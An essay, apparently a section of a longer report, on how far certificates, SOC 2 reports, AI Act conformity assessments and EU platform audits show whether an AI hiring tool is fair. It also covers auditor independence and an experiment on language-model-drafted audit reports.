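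A company that only rents out servers has a strong case for neutrality. A company that also supplies the model has a weaker one, because it receives the prompts, writes terms about hiring and can change how the tool behaves overnight. Many large firms now do both, and they shouldn't be able to claim the neutrality of a server company for a model they sell.

A provider can act on hiring bias without reading applicants' CVs. AWS's terms already let the company ask customers about their intended uses and compliance. A model supplier could use a similar clause to request a paired test and a summary of overrides each year from every customer that declares a hiring use. Some customers would hide the use or send poor evidence, and the supplier would need staff who could recognise a bad test. But a customer that had never compared applications with and without career gaps would at least have to do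 so once. A company that only rents out servers could reasonably do less. It should preserve its records when a regulator asks, and act on a court's order or a regulator's finding rather than its own suspicion.

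## How much is a certificate or an audit report worth?

An employer that asks the CV tool's vendor whether the tool is fair may receive a certificate. Most certificates cover how a firm organises its work, so the certificate can be genuine even if nobody has checked whether the tool marks down career gaps.

### Four documents a vendor might send

A management-system certificate shows that a firm manages AI in an organised way. The main standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), requires policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside certification body checks that these exist and that staff follow them. But the standard sets no limit on, for example, the gap between women's and men's selection rates. A firm could follow its bias procedure, record a large gap, accept it as a risk and keep its certificate.

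A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on the controls at a service company, such as a cloud host or software vendor. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but there is no category for fairness. A type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A type 2 report can be good evidence that nobody changed the CV tool without approval, but an approved change can still make the tool biased.

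A conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act deals more directly with the product. Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must establish that the system meets the Act's requirements, sign a declaration and add the CE mark. For hiring tools, Article 43 lets the vendor do this assessment itself. From December 2027, a CE mark on the CV tool will therefore mean that the vendor has declared the tool compliant, perhaps without an outside check.

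| Document | What the assessor examines | What an employer may infer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The firm's policies, responsibilities and reviews | The firm has a working process for managing AI risks |
| SOC 2 report, type 2 | Selected controls over several months | The firm probably controlled access and changes as it described |
| AI Act conformity assessment | The system's design, documents and test results | The vendor takes legal responsibility for claiming that the system complies |
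| Test of one system | The outputs of a particular version | How that version treated the groups and cases in the test |

Only the last document is direct evidence of how the tool treats women. The others still have some value, because a vendor with good change control is more likely to notice when a new language model alters the tool's scores. An employer should ask for the test first and treat the certificates as a reason to expect the vendor to repeat it.

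### The standards behind the certificates

Standards will help vendors work out what the AI Act's requirements mean. According to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies, a high-risk system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A standard counts as harmonised here once the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

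In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the Act. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers quality management, which BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links to Article 17 of the Act. The standard therefore applies to a vendor's processes, and following it does not establish that the CV tool meets the Act's requirements on bias, logs or human oversight.

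The standards that matter more for the CV tool were further behind. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that drafts on risk management and logging were out for public consultation. The drafts on bias and on data quality had only gone to the Commission, with consultation expected in September.

The people who write the bias standard may in effect choose which measure of bias vendors use, so it matters who takes part. On 27 November the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

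ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) describes AI certification as a new market that needs specific competence criteria for its staff. The standard should make ISO/IEC 42001 certificates more consistent, but they will still certify the organisation, not the model. An employer can at least ask whether an accreditation body has checked the vendor's certifier against ISO/IEC 42006.

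### What counts as enough evidence

Auditing standards require evidence to be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant to the claim and comes from a reliable source. A thousand signed approval forms are plenty of evidence that managers approve software changes, but they are irrelevant to whether the CV tool treats women fairly. A vendor's summary of its bias tests is relevant, but less reliable than results the auditor produced independently.

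Even when the evidence is relevant, a small sample with no failures can mislead, as it can with a recruiter's decisions. If 25 randomly chosen software changes all had approval, as many as 11% of all the changes could still have lacked it.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list the techniques that auditors have inherited from financial auditing. Applied to the CV tool, they would look like this:

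- inspection: reading the vendor's bias policy or ranking code
- observation: watching a recruiter restore a rejected applicant
- inquiry: asking the vendor's engineers how they test for bias
- confirmation: asking the model provider which version it supplied
- re-performance: repeating the vendor's bias tests

An auditor who relies mainly on inquiry and inspection learns what the vendor believes or has written down, but has to run the tool to find out how it behaves. A ranking model can also change the day after the audit, and Solarova and colleagues add that inquiry and inspection suit systems that change little from day to day, such as accounting controls.

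The level of assurance also affects what a reader can conclude. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than past financial information, "reasonable assurance" means that the auditor has enough evidence to state a positive conclusion. "Limited assurance" means only that the auditor made less extensive checks and found nothing to suggest the claim was wrong. Readers can easily miss the difference in a report of several hundred pages.

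### What audits of the largest platforms contained

The EU already requires audits of algorithms on a large scale. Its Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines hire an independent auditor every year, and the first 19 companies published their reports at the end of 2024. These audits cover social media, shopping and search, but the auditors faced much the same problem as an auditor of the CV tool, because they had to check software whose behaviour they couldn't determine from a policy document.

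Solarova and colleagues compared audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule they examined bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. The accounting firm EY reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate. For Facebook, the auditors accepted users' stated ages as sufficient for reasonable certainty, although children can lie.

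KPMG, which audited TikTok, was more candid about another rule, writing that it could not get enough evidence on all the changes to the recommendation system to confirm that users' choices had worked throughout the year. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. A ranking of the platforms by audit results could therefore reflect how frank their auditors were rather than how well the platforms complied.

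Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, objects that auditors often measured platforms against the platforms' own definitions. This is like letting the CV tool's vendor define "bias" as a gap of more than 30 points and asking the auditor to confirm that there is none. Under its agreement with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. EY also gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, because the European Commission was investigating the company and might hold contrary evidence. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems".

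These critics could read only the public versions, and the confidential ones may describe better tests. Holznagel (2025) makes a similar point about the platforms' own risk assessments. By law, the public reports need to contain only the results, so a report with little detail doesn't prove that the assessment was superficial.

The auditors also had a difficult first year. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, by authors from KPMG, notes that the final rules on how to conduct the audits arrived during the period being audited. It adds that the auditors still found platforms failing to meet several obligations. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* attributes much of the inconsistency to missing standards and definitions. Late rules may excuse limited testing in the first year, but they don't explain why an auditor should say nothing about the obligations that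 most worry the regulator.

The reports did contain some useful facts. According to Holznagel, Facebook's audit showed that the company considers a decision on a user's complaint "timely" if it is made within 72 hours, a standard that regulators and users can now challenge.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may redact

An auditor can follow every professional standard and still depend on the company it audits. The table compares the usual arrangements.

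| Work | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The certified firm | The firm, with the certifier's agreement | The firm usually keeps the audit report private |
| SOC 2 report | The audited firm | The firm chooses the services and any extra categories | The firm, often through confidentiality agreements |
| Digital Services Act audit | The platform | The law, although auditors have withheld opinions | The platform may redact confidential information; regulators get the full report |
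| Hugging Face investigation | No fee; free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI and the investigators | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

The social network X's audits show what can happen when the client chooses the auditor. Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to issue negative opinions on a platform's management of systemic risks. X declined to follow its recommendations on those risks, citing the European Commission's continuing investigation. For the second round, X hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusions on matters under investigation.

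This doesn't prove that X changed auditors to get a less critical report. Companies may have good reasons to switch, and some EU rules on other audits require periodic changes. But any auditor can see that the one critical firm lost its client. Three firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, so each has several clients to lose.

Refusing a fee solves only part of the problem, as the six-day Hugging Face investigation shows. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR, an AI evaluation group, took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, explains that the agreed scope of seven questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. METR is more open than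 most paid auditors about the pressures on it. It acknowledges that it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

### When a machine writes the report

Auditors can increasingly draft reports with help from language models, which makes it easy to produce a long document full of citations. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested whether the citations in such reports support the conclusions.

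The experiment used 60 passages from laws and policies on AI. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had to identify the obligations and other issues in each passage and cite evidence for its findings. It wrote ten reports per passage, each from a different set of evidence, for a total of 600. Some sets contained notes on the passage. Others contained readings from inside a second model that had processed the passage, such as labels for the features that were active. In one set, these readings came from a different passage, and the model writing the report was not told.

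Reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except for misuse of evidence.

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Readings from inside a model | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

With the internal readings alone, reports contained 10.1 citations on average, compared with 3.9 for the notes, but their claims had weaker support. With readings from the wrong passage, the average fell only slightly, to 9.7. Of those 60 reports, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, meaning they were mostly right about the policy but cited unrelated evidence. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

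The model could reach correct conclusions because it still had the passage. An auditor of the CV tool would have no such text, so irrelevant evidence might be more harmful there. But Qwen 2.5 7B is far weaker than the leading models of December 2026, which may notice a mismatch more often. The experiment also involved interpreting policies, not auditing a working product.

Its method is worth using with any model. Before an audit firm relies on software to draft reports, it can insert another client's logs and check whether the draft flags them. If the draft cites the wrong logs without a caveat, a person has to trace every important claim back to its source.

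### What would make these reports more useful?

The easiest remedy is a standard summary of how the audit was done, which would take little time to fill in. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes a proposal for "audit cards", which would state the type and level of access the auditor had. A card for the CV tool could also give the version tested, the number of queries, who paid, who chose the questions, what the auditor asked for and didn't get, and who could redact the report. A card can show that an audit was weak but can't make it stronger, and a vendor may refuse to let the auditor publish some of the entries.

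A public repository would let employers compare audits of the same tool and spot copied text, such as the nearly identical reports that Solarova and colleagues found for Facebook and Instagram. But firms may commission fewer voluntary audits if they have to publish the bad ones, since some New York employers already paid for audits and kept them private. A repository could reduce this problem by giving regulators the full report and the public a shorter version, but someone would then have to check that the shorter version is fair.

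Accreditation can keep out auditors who don't understand AI. But small specialist firms may find it hard to afford, so it could leave even more of the work to the large accounting firms. It also addresses competence better than independence. The Digital Services Act already requires auditors to have technical expertise, but they still declined to assess algorithms.

Regulators could instead commission the audits. An auditor who works for the regulator has no reason to please the vendor, and the vendor can't replace a critical one. Solarova and colleagues mention state-funded auditing bodies and rotating audit firms as options that policymakers have overlooked. Commissioning audits takes public money, and Colorado's small enforcement budget for its new act would not buy many. A regulator also needs staff who can write a good brief and recognise poor work, or it will pay for the same thin reports.

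As a compromise, vendors could pay into a common fund, and the regulator could assign an accredited auditor and set the minimum scope. A firm like FTI could then publish a negative opinion without losing its next contract, though this would not guarantee a good audit. Vendors would pass the cost on to employers, and it would be hardest on small vendors, so the requirement should probably start with tools that screen large numbers of people.
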